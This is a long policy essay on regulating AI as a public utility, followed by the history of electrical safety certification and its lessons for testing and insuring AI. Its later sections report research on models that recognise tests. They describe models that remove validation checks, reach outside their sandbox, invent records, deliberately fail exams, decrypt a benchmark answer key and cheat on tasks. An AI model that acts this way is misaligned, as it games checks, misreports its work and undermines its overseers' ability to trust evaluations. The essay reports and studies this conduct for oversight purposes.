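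In return for all this, the company usually gets a territory without competitors. Samuel Insull asked for this bargain in 1898, when he told the electricity industry's trade association that states should regulate prices and grant exclusive franchises. People have argued ever since about whom the arrangement benefits. Sitaraman notes that some call utility law "antimonopoly" because it curbs abuses of power, while others call it "regulatory capture" because businesses can gain from it. He attributes the confusion to the law's many aims, which include building a reliable system across a whole region, preventing monopoly prices and giving everyone access.

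### Grain warehouses and the public interest

The leading American case on why some businesses have these duties is the Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which Chicago grain warehouse owners challenged a state law that capped their storage charges. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through the city on its way to the Atlantic coast, and the warehouses stood between the railway tracks and the harbour. In 1874 the fourteen warehouses had about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all. These firms agreed on their prices and published them each January.

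Chief Justice Morrison Waite upheld the cap, relying on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written that private property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Hale's example was the only wharf in a port, whose owner could charge no more than a reasonable fee because every ship had to use it. Waite thought the Chicago firms might have a "virtual" monopoly of the same kind, since they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from all who passed. He did not think it mattered that the business was new and growing fast, or that nobody could find an earlier law quite like this one.

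Justice Stephen Field, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois*, argued that the public has at least as great an interest in houses as in grain warehouses. He thought the majority's reasoning would let a legislature fix the rent of every home. He added that a tailor's shop would stay private even if the state declared it a public workshop.

Field's objection is a good one against loose arguments for regulating AI. Millions of people rely on AI, but they also rely on shoes and supermarkets. Waite's point about the gateway is more useful because it focuses on whether customers can bypass the supplier.

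Geography would probably be a bigger obstacle today than the Constitution. The Court followed *Munn* in *Budd v. New York* and upheld a maximum charge of five-eighths of a cent a bushel for handling grain, according to Justia. In the 1890s it began to strike down rates that denied companies a fair return, but it later gave regulators much more freedom. Geography complicated the regulation of railways. In 1886 the Court ruled that states could not directly regulate railway traffic between states, and the next year Congress created a federal commission to do so. An AI developer might serve a customer in Ohio from a data centre in Texas, so a commission that set its prices would probably have to be federal too.

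### When one supplier is cheaper than two

Economists give a more exact reason for regulating power lines. Suppose a town uses 200 million kilowatt-hours a year. The lines cost $10 million a year, and each kilowatt-hour costs another 5 cents to generate. With one company, the lines add 5 cents to each kilowatt-hour, for a total of 10 cents. If two companies each build a full set of lines and split the customers evenly, each has to recover $10 million from 100 million kilowatt-hours, and the total rises to 15 cents.

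Competition is therefore wasteful here, and it probably wouldn't last, since the company with more customers could undercut its rival and drive it out of business. The survivor could then charge 20 or 30 cents. If a regulator set the price at 5 cents, the cost of one more kilowatt-hour, the company would never recover the cost of its lines. The usual compromise is to let one company supply everybody at a price close to its average cost, including a fair profit.

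### Setting the price of a token

To find that price, a commission works out how much the company needs to collect from its customers in a year, which regulators call the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

The asset base is what the company has invested in its plant, minus the depreciation it has already charged to customers. Depreciation spreads the cost of the plant over its expected life, and the allowed return pays lenders and shareholders. Dividing the total by expected sales gives an average price.

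Suppose an AI company has $100 billion of new chips and data centres and spends $20 billion a year running them. The commission allows a 9% return, and the company expects to sell 49 quadrillion tokens in the first year. The table shows the first-year price under three assumptions about how long the assets will last.

| Assumed life | Operating cost | Depreciation | Return | Revenue requirement | Price per million tokens |
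|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $20bn | $33.3bn | $9bn | $62.3bn | $1.27 |
| 5 years | $20bn | $20bn | $9bn | $49bn | $1.00 |
| 40 years | $20bn | $2.5bn | $9bn | $31.5bn | $0.64 |

Forty years would be a reasonable lifespan to assume for a power station, but AI chips have a much shorter one, and its length is disputed. If the commission assumed forty years and the equipment was worthless after five, customers would have paid off only $12.5 billion of the $100 billion. Either they would go on paying for worthless equipment or the investors would lose the remaining $87.5 billion.

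The formula also gives the company a reason to buy too much equipment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company has this incentive when its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital. If the AI company could raise money at 6%, another $10 billion of chips would bring its owners an extra $300 million a year. Much of the fall in AI prices has come from better-designed models that need fewer chips, but under this formula such a model would shrink the company's asset base and therefore its profit.

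Utility regulation is also hard to apply to research. Regulators generally allow a return only on assets that are "used and useful" to customers. A $1 billion training run that produced a worse model than the previous one would probably fail that test, and a company that can't recover the cost of failed experiments or keep the profit from successful ones will try fewer of them.

Rate cases also often take most of a year. In that time, the cost of a given result could fall several-fold, and a price that looked reasonable when the hearings began would be far too high. The commission would also need separate prices for different models, because their tokens aren't interchangeable. For all these reasons, price-setting is the part of utility law that suits AI least.

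### Sitaraman's layers and tools

Regulators can use the rest of utility law without setting prices. Sitaraman thinks the two main questions about AI are which layers of the industry need regulation and which legal tools suit each layer. He says utility law never followed a single blueprint. It has covered railways and banks, but also wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers decided which businesses to include by looking for a family resemblance.

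The businesses they included tend to sell inputs that other people use for their own purposes, and to sell services, which customers can't resell to one another. Competition is also usually limited, whether because one firm or a few can supply the whole market most efficiently (a natural monopoly or oligopoly), because a network becomes more valuable as more people join, or because changing supplier is difficult. A model that customers reach over the internet fits this description fairly well, but an open-weight model fits less well because anyone with suitable chips can copy and run it.

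Two years earlier, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had divided the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question uses all four. ChatGPT is an application, and at the time it used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

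They were most interested in separating the cloud from the layers above it. Their precedent is a 1906 law that stopped railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, which removed their reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule for AI would stop a cloud company from owning a model developer that competes with its customers. Cloud companies would then sell computing as a commodity, like electricity. Google would presumably have to split its cloud business from its Gemini models.

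A milder rule would let Google keep both but require it to treat outside developers as it treats its own. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this harder to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, but has to examine contracts and technical decisions to find favouritism, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* nevertheless recommends equal terms for access to models and hardware.

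They also favour interoperability, the ability to combine or swap different suppliers' products. American telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they switch provider. The AI equivalent might be a common format for sending requests to models, so that a software firm could replace OpenAI's model with Google's without rewriting its product. Firms can already do some of this through services such as OpenRouter, so this would be a modest requirement.

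The obvious alternative to utility regulation is antitrust law, which punishes firms that abuse a monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman think it acts too late and too slowly, one case at a time. The Supreme Court has also narrowed antitrust law. In 2009, the Court rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. It reasoned that AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all, but utility law would create one.

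Separation can reduce efficiency, as they partly acknowledge. Google designs its chips, data centres and models to work together, and some of its efficiency may come from that. They would leave chips and cloud computing together for now if regulators found that the combination helps. The same reasoning could apply to clouds and models, which they are much more willing to separate.

### Is any layer a natural monopoly?

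Chips are the most concentrated layer. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML among the few firms that dominate it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so that one step may be a natural monopoly. Nvidia's position is less secure, because AMD sells competing chips and Google and Amazon design their own. Utility law would still be an odd remedy, because a chip is a good that its buyer can keep or resell, and an American commission has no power over prices in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

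Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and Equitable Growth says that changing provider can be difficult and costly. But the cloud doesn't seem to be a natural monopoly like the wires in a street. A very large data centre may be cheaper to run per chip than a small one, yet the market needs hundreds of them, and there is no obvious reason why one company with thirty should have much lower costs than three companies with ten each. The cloud looks more like an oligopoly whose customers find it hard to leave, a problem that interoperability rules address directly.

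Models are the hardest layer to judge. In the interview *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania argues that as AI systems become more expensive to develop, fewer companies can compete, which pushes the industry towards one supplier or a few. Karpathy's comparison of training with building the grid fits this argument, since a company pays for either before it can serve customers.

The size of the effect depends on how training costs compare with sales. Suppose a leading model costs $5 billion to train and is replaced after a year, during which customers buy 50 quadrillion tokens. Producing each million tokens costs 50 cents, excluding training. With a single supplier, the total cost is 60 cents per million tokens. If three suppliers each train a model and share the same sales, the average is 80 cents. If training costs $50 billion instead, the average is $1.50 with one supplier and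 $3.50 with three.

In the cheaper case, customers might be willing to pay the extra 20 cents to have three suppliers. A second model may be better at some jobs, whereas a second power line carries the same current as the first. The threat of losing customers also makes suppliers improve their models. In the more expensive case, the duplication is hard to justify, and most of the suppliers might fail anyway. So the argument for natural monopoly would become much stronger if training costs grew faster than the market for AI.

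That doesn't seem to have happened so far. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Open-weight models trail the best models by only about four months on the same index. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek caught the American giants "flat footed" by matching or beating their models with a fraction of the resources. A natural monopolist should be able to pull away from such a competitor.

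These figures have limits. The lead could change hands 17 times among three or four companies that compete vigorously but still form an oligopoly. The index also measures only what models can do, and a company may keep its customers long after losing the lead if they have built their systems around its model.

Open-weight models may not be a permanent check on the leaders either. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that these models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds, and that a dominant firm can give software away to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android. They warned in 2024 that open models might quickly fall behind, citing the small market shares of the Linux operating system on desktop computers and of the Firefox browser. Two years later the gap was four months, which suggests that they were too pessimistic. Their Linux example was also selective, because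 Linux runs most of the world's servers. But open models do depend on those companies' chips and clouds, and a developer that now publishes its models can stop.

Starting a company that builds applications on someone else's model is fairly cheap, and a great many companies do it. Their main problem is the terms on which they get access to the model.

### Regulation without a monopoly

An advocate of regulation can accept most of this and reply that utility law never required a single supplier. Nine firms controlled the Chicago warehouses. American regulators have set prices or controlled entry for railways, airlines, lorries, banks and insurers, all industries with several competitors. In 1934 the Supreme Court even let New York fix the price of milk, and said there was no closed list of businesses that a state could regulate this way. On this view, a regulator should ask how much power suppliers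 have over their customers, however many suppliers there are.

The reply answers the legal objection, but the history of those industries also shows the risk of letting a regulator control who enters a market. From 1938 a federal board decided which airlines could fly between states, on what routes and at what fares. It did not admit one new major airline in forty years. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less for similar distances. Congress began to remove the controls in 1978. A commission with power over entry to the AI market might have kept out an American equivalent of DeepSeek on the ground that the country already had enough developers.

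The case for requiring model suppliers to offer all customers equal terms is therefore much stronger than the case for fixed prices or exclusive franchises. A rule against favouritism would do some good if the market has only four suppliers, and little harm if it turns out to have ten. An exclusive franchise would end the competition that has brought prices down.

Others base a duty to serve on people's need for AI. Crowcroft and colleagues observe that AI companies trained their models on writing and research that the public produced over centuries, and they compare a fair system of access to the public library. They also note that the EU's AI Act puts many duties on developers but gives citizens no right to use AI. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, asks whether access to AI is following a common path, starting as a privilege and becoming a right once people can't take a full part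 in society without the technology.

But a need doesn't determine who should meet it. Everybody needs food, and governments mostly help people who can't afford it by giving them money or vouchers rather than by making grocers public utilities. Public libraries are a taxpayer-funded public service, so Crowcroft and colleagues' comparison supports public provision at least as well as it supports a duty on private companies.

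### Public models, charters and shares

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued since 2023 that governments should build AI models and offer them to the public alongside commercial ones. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre did something similar in September 2025, when they released an open model called Apertus.

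B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, interviewed in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), describes "public AI" as open source and as public infrastructure. Cavello is less interested in taking revenue from big companies than in ensuring they are no longer "the only players in town". Narechania and Sitaraman support a public cloud for similar reasons, but warn that the government must own it, because renting computing from Amazon or Microsoft on researchers' behalf would strengthen the companies the public cloud is supposed to compete with.

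Public AI has a precedent in electricity. Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power projects to act as a "yardstick", so that people could compare private companies' prices with what electricity cost to supply. A public AI model could serve this purpose only if it were good enough to be a real alternative, and keeping up with frontier models would be expensive for a government. In *Public Options*, Sitaraman finds that each way of providing public AI involves tradeoffs, including how much it requires of the state and how far it depends on companies. A public model could still be useful for translation, schoolwork or filling in forms, since a year-old model is usually good enough for these tasks.

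Representative Pramila Jayapal's bill is closer to utility regulation. It would require every AI company that operates in the United States to obtain a public charter, much as banks do, according to Common Dreams. The government could revoke the charter for especially serious harm, and it would test models in its own facilities, approve them before release and control a "kill switch". The bill would also ban surveillance pricing, which uses people's personal data to charge them different prices.

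The charter controls who can enter the market, and the pricing ban resembles the rule that a utility must treat similar customers alike. But the announced terms include neither a duty to serve everyone nor a commission to set the general level of prices. The bill is mainly about safety and corporate conduct, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compared it to the rules for banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. A charter that every developer needs could also protect the largest ones, which can most easily afford the lawyers and testing.

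Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the public own part of the leading AI firms. His bill would levy a one-time tax, paid in shares, of 50% of the stock of those with annual revenue of at least $200 million, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reported. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. A seven-member commission could use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered bad for the country, and companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

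A public fund that owns half of OpenAI would have almost the opposite effect on prices from utility regulation, because the fund gains when OpenAI's profits rise, whereas a power commission protects the public by keeping profits down. The New Republic adds that taxpayers would be tied to the success of companies whose data centres and effect on jobs many of them dislike. Cavello doubts that ownership is the right focus when the economic future of these companies is so uncertain. If AI shares crashed, the dividend would shrink.

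| Proposal | Effect on private AI companies | Is it utility regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman's rules | Equal terms for customers, separation of some businesses | Yes |
| Jayapal's charter | Federal permission to operate and to release models | Partly: it controls entry |
| Sanders's fund | The public takes half of their stock | No, apart from the separation of businesses |
| Public models and clouds | A new public competitor | No |

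The last column isn't a ranking. A government could reasonably prefer public models to utility regulation, or want both. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024) treats the two as separate policies.

Neither bill has become law. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have publicly opposed legislative restrictions on AI. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

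### A duty to serve and dangerous functions

Any duty to serve everyone conflicts with a developer's reasons for holding some abilities back. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to The Free Press Journal, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

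A strict duty to serve would forbid the restriction on Astra, which depends entirely on who the customers are and what they want to do. A power company can't require customers to prove that they will put the electricity to good use, and it usually doesn't know what they use it for.

But utility law is more flexible than that. Carriers have long been able to refuse dangerous cargo, and Narechania and Sitaraman say that most platforms have to be open to everyone "with limited exceptions". The rule against discrimination requires equal treatment only for similar customers, and a hospital's security team is not similar to an anonymous stranger when both ask for a way to break into the hospital's network.

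The harder problem is that OpenAI chooses the testers. Suppose a large defence contractor and a twelve-person security firm both apply for the restricted functions, and OpenAI accepts only the contractor. OpenAI may have rejected the smaller firm because its security was weak, or because it sells a product that competes with OpenAI's own. An outsider can't tell which, and the firm has nowhere to appeal.

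A regulator could allow the restriction but reduce that discretion. It could require OpenAI to publish its conditions for access, such as a verified identity, written permission from the owner of any system being tested, and a log of what the model did. OpenAI would have to apply the same conditions to its partners and its own products, give reasons for each refusal, and accept a quick independent review. Everyone would keep a right to the model's ordinary functions. A developer could still cut off a function immediately in an emergency and justify the decision afterwards, but would need permission in advance to withdraw one for commercial reasons.

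This would require someone to check identities and read the logs, which intrudes on customers' privacy in a way that an electricity meter mostly doesn't. Narechania and Sitaraman raise the possibility of licensing all users of clouds or models, or making suppliers liable for what users do so that suppliers screen them. They acknowledge that such duties might raise barriers to entry. The small security firm could have a right of appeal but not enough money to meet the conditions.

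The regulator would also need its own experts to judge whether a function is dangerous. A company might exaggerate a risk to reserve a valuable product for favoured customers, or understate it to sell the product to everyone. Laws on safety certification and audits could supply some of the evidence.

None of this works for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot refuse a customer. If open-weight models reach Astra's cyber abilities about four months after it, in line with their general lag on Epoch's index, the restriction will mainly have delayed wider access to those abilities. The terms of access would then matter a great deal during those four months, because firms with early access can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

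## How electricity was made safe, and what carries over to AI

Public-utility law governs who can buy electricity and at what price. Engineers and insurers wrote separate rules to stop it from killing customers or burning down their houses. The South African columnist Jennie Ridyard drew on those rules in her response to Altman's G20 speech, *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, published in The Citizen in September 2026. She wrote that she had wanted him to be wrong but decided he was probably right. Electricity comes with qualified electricians, circuit breakers and bathrooms without sockets, and a South African who sells a house needs a certificate for its wiring. If AI is like electricity, Ridyard argued, it needs strict regulation too. She was unimpressed that the G20 ministers had only agreed to review and adapt rules that no longer fit new technologies.

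Like Altman, she takes one fact about electricity and applies it to AI. His fact was that a country can't do without electricity, and hers is that electricity is dangerous without rules. Anyone who thinks the comparison proves his conclusion has to accept hers as well. A country could act on both by adopting AI and regulating it strictly. But neither argument shows that the kind of rules used for electricity would work for AI. Whether they would depends on why they worked for electricity.

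Ridyard also mentioned the pollution from burning coal, oil and gas for power, which electrical safety rules never dealt with. Those rules cover shocks and fires, which happen close to the wire and usually soon after something goes wrong.

### Wires over New York

By the late 1880s, poles in lower Manhattan carried a tangle of telegraph, telephone and power lines. Some street lamps ran on thousands of volts, and the insulation on their wires often rotted in the weather. On 11 October 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a wire that should have been harmless but was in contact with a power line elsewhere. The current killed him, and his body hung in the wires above a lunchtime crowd for most of an hour. The city wanted to cut down unsafe lines, but the lighting companies went to court and delayed the work until December.

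Such deaths were conspicuous but few. George Westinghouse, whose company sold alternating-current equipment, pointed out that in 1888 streetcars had killed 64 New Yorkers, wagons and omnibuses 55, gas 23 and electricity only 5. He had an obvious reason to choose those figures. They are also a poor measure of the risk to each user, because far more people had gas than electricity.

Westinghouse was replying to Thomas Edison. Edison's direct current reached homes at about 110 volts, which seldom killed anyone, but sending it much more than a mile was uneconomical. Alternating current could travel a long way at high voltage, and a transformer near the customer then lowered the voltage. In an 1889 article in the *North American Review*, Edison called for legal limits on voltage and said that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. His ally Harold Brown had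 killed dogs with alternating current in front of reporters and engineers, and helped get a Westinghouse generator chosen for New York's first electric chair.

Edison was right that high voltages killed people but wrong about the remedy, a low legal limit on voltage that would have favored the direct current he sold. The limit would have prevented some deaths, but it would also have ruled out most long-distance power. Alternating current won because it was much cheaper to transmit, and engineers reduced its dangers with better insulation, buried cables and connections to earth. Like Edison, AI executives who ask for regulation may be sincere about a danger and still prefer the rule that suits their own company.

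### Insurers, a laboratory and a code

Electrical fires cost far more than shocks, and insurers had to pay for them. In the early 1880s the insurers of New England textile mills counted 23 fires among 65 mills that had installed electric light. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, began requiring customers to apply to it before using electric light and to have wires with 50% more conductivity than the lamps needed. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*.

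The extra conductivity was meant to keep the wires cooler. A current heats a wire in proportion to the wire's resistance and to the square of the current, so raising the conductivity by half lowers both the resistance and the heat by a third. Doubling the current quadruples the heat, which is why overloaded wires start fires. Edison had patented a fuse in 1880, a short piece of metal that melts before the rest of the circuit becomes dangerously hot.

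Suppose a wire can safely carry 15 amps at 120 volts, enough for 1,800 watts. Two 1,500-watt heaters on the same circuit draw 25 amps and produce 2.8 times as much heat in the wire as is safe. A fuse melts or a circuit breaker opens a switch, and the current stops, regardless of what the heaters are for or who plugged them in.

President Grover Cleveland lit 100,000 bulbs with one switch at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, according to UL Standards & Engagement. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the fair's wiring for fire risks. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair had no major electrical fire and helped to show that people could use alternating current safely. Merrill then set up a one-room laboratory above a fire-patrol station. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* describes how two insurers' bodies, the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the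 Western Insurance Association, financed it. Merrill had spent $350 on equipment when he signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*.

These accounts come mostly from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the organisation that Merrill founded, and probably give him more credit than other inspectors would. But they show how certification worked. Manufacturers submitted a sample, and the laboratory tried to make it fail. From 1906 UL also licensed a label for approved goods and sent inspectors to the factories to check that the goods produced there matched the sample.

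Rules for installing wires were less orderly. By the end of 1895 the United States had five recognised standards for electrical equipment, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. Delegates from the interested trades met in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896 to agree on one. Mike Holt Enterprises' *National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules* lists among those present Merrill, for the National Board of Fire Underwriters, and Francis Crocker, the Columbia professor who later collected manufacturers' reports on electric drive. The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*.

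The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. According to its preface, the delegates voted unanimously to recommend it to their associations. It wasn't a law, but an insurer could refuse to cover a building that didn't meet it, and cities and states later wrote it into their own rules. The National Fire Protection Association took over the code in 1911 and still revises it.

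None of this made electricity completely safe. American homes now have devices in bathrooms and outdoors that cut off the current within a fraction of a second if some of it leaks away, perhaps through a person, but the code only began to require them around 1970. The association estimates that wiring and lighting equipment still start roughly 30,000 home fires a year in the United States, and that these fires kill several hundred people.

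### What the system depended on

Engineers could calculate how hot a wire would get before anybody installed it. They knew less about the human body, and much of the research on how small a current can stop a heart came decades later, so the early rules relied partly on experience and guesswork. AI developers have no equation that predicts from a model's parameters whether it will obey a warning, so they have to run the model and watch. Rules based on experience could still help, as they did in 1881, but AI developers have to rely more on test results than electrical engineers did, because they have so little theory to check the results against.

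Electrical failures were also easy to notice, and most did their damage in one place. When a mill burned, the insurer knew, and an investigator could often find the charred joint. AI failures can be harder to see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that the company's audits found models that removed validation checks because these were blocking their progress. Other models tried to recover lost data from outside their isolated environment, or made up replacement records without telling the user. A user may not discover for months that plausible records were invented. Millions of people may also use the same model, so a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day.

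Certification also assumes that a product behaves in the laboratory as it will in use. Companies have sometimes deliberately violated that assumption. Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit-breaker panels to many American homes, and in 1980 its new owner disclosed that the company had obtained many of its UL listings by deceptive means. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls while the test ran. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

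In both cases people at the company decided to cheat. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anybody planning it.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It weakens a test only if the model also behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, and then the size of the error depends on how often that happens:

measured failure rate = (share of tests recognised × failure rate when it recognises a test) + (share not recognised × failure rate otherwise)

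Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1% of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 2.8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The new model looks almost twice as safe, although it still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

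In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It concerned "covert actions", in which a model deliberately hides or distorts something relevant, for instance by failing an exam on purpose because a high score would stop its release. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios, that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's attempts and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's.

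A thirtyfold improvement is harder to interpret for an AI model than for a toaster, because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that this might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers therefore edited that reasoning to state either that the models were being tested or that they were not, and let them continue from there. The models took fewer covert actions in the first case and more in the second. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the researchers also saw mentions of tests increase sharply during training that was meant only to make a model more capable.

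Newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question alerted them to the possibility of a test. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese developers' models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

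A tester can't rely on answers alone to show whether the model has recognized a test. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of each of six open-weight models distinguished tests from ordinary requests to some degree. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of recognizing a test, and the internal signal was a poor guide to which answers would. Anthropic similarly reports that its Mythos 5 model has significant awareness of evaluation, which is "not always verbalized".

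*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a November paper from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Statements that they were being tested appeared in the models' output in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

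The models' guesses about the purpose of the test probably explain much of the gap. Some models thought the warning was a planted malicious instruction they were supposed to ignore. Infobae gives a success rate of 22.8% for attempts in which the model made this mistake and 61.3% for those in which it guessed correctly. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the results didn't change significantly, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The test cases and the real ones matched only roughly, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's private records.

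A small experiment published the same month fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other research has found that talk of being tested has little effect on what models do.

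So a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. An engineer who isn't sure how hot a wire will get can fit a thicker one, but an AI tester who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it by adding a margin. The tests are still worth running, because OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. That finding supports using the tests to rank models, but not to certify them, because a certified product has to meet a fixed standard.

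Some models can recognize when they are being tested, which can make the results unreliable. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, working through 1,266 web-search problems, twice worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answer key. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

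OpenAI warns that a test environment that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so better disguises may help only for a while. Monitoring models in real use is the equivalent of measuring car exhaust on the road. OpenAI does this, but says that monitors miss things, that rare failures take a long time to appear, and that blocking a dangerous action hides what the model would have done next. Another method is to adjust the model's internal activity during a test so that it acts as if it were dealing with a real user. One research team made this work on a model it had trained to behave differently under test. An outside laboratory could use either method only if the developer gave it access.

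### Auditors and insurers for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, to examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has promised to do this, and Altman has called independent auditors an exciting idea, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. Such a team would do for AI roughly what UL's factory inspectors did for appliances, though UL's inspectors had a published standard to check against.

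State legislators have started work on other parts of the system. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 proposed further measures. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. An audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but it doesn't improve how well those tests predict what the model will do.

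Who pays for a mistaken certificate also matters. The insurers who financed Merrill's laboratory lost money when he passed a dangerous product, so they wanted him to be strict. An auditor paid by the developer has more reason to be lenient. The original SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, moving part of the cost of a wrong certificate onto the people the model harmed.

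Insurance could restore the old incentive if insurers can price the risk. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of a $5,000 electrical fire. The insurer can expect about 20 fires and $100,000 in claims a year, and the total won't vary much. If better wiring halves the number of fires, the insurer can offer a discount for it and still make a profit. Suppose instead that the shops all use one AI model, which has a 0.2% chance a year of a fault that costs every shop $5,000. Claims still average $100,000 a year, but most years have none, and about one year in 500 has $50 million. The insurer learns almost nothing about the risk from the years without claims, and a single year with them could bankrupt it.

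Insurers have noticed the difference. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, were asking regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one supplier's mistake.

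Others see a business in insuring AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. That same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, an arrangement close to Merrill's. These policies are most promising for ordinary mistakes with a known cost, such as a chatbot offering customers a refund they aren't due. Their payouts are strictly limited, so they give little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

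### Safe parts in a fragile system

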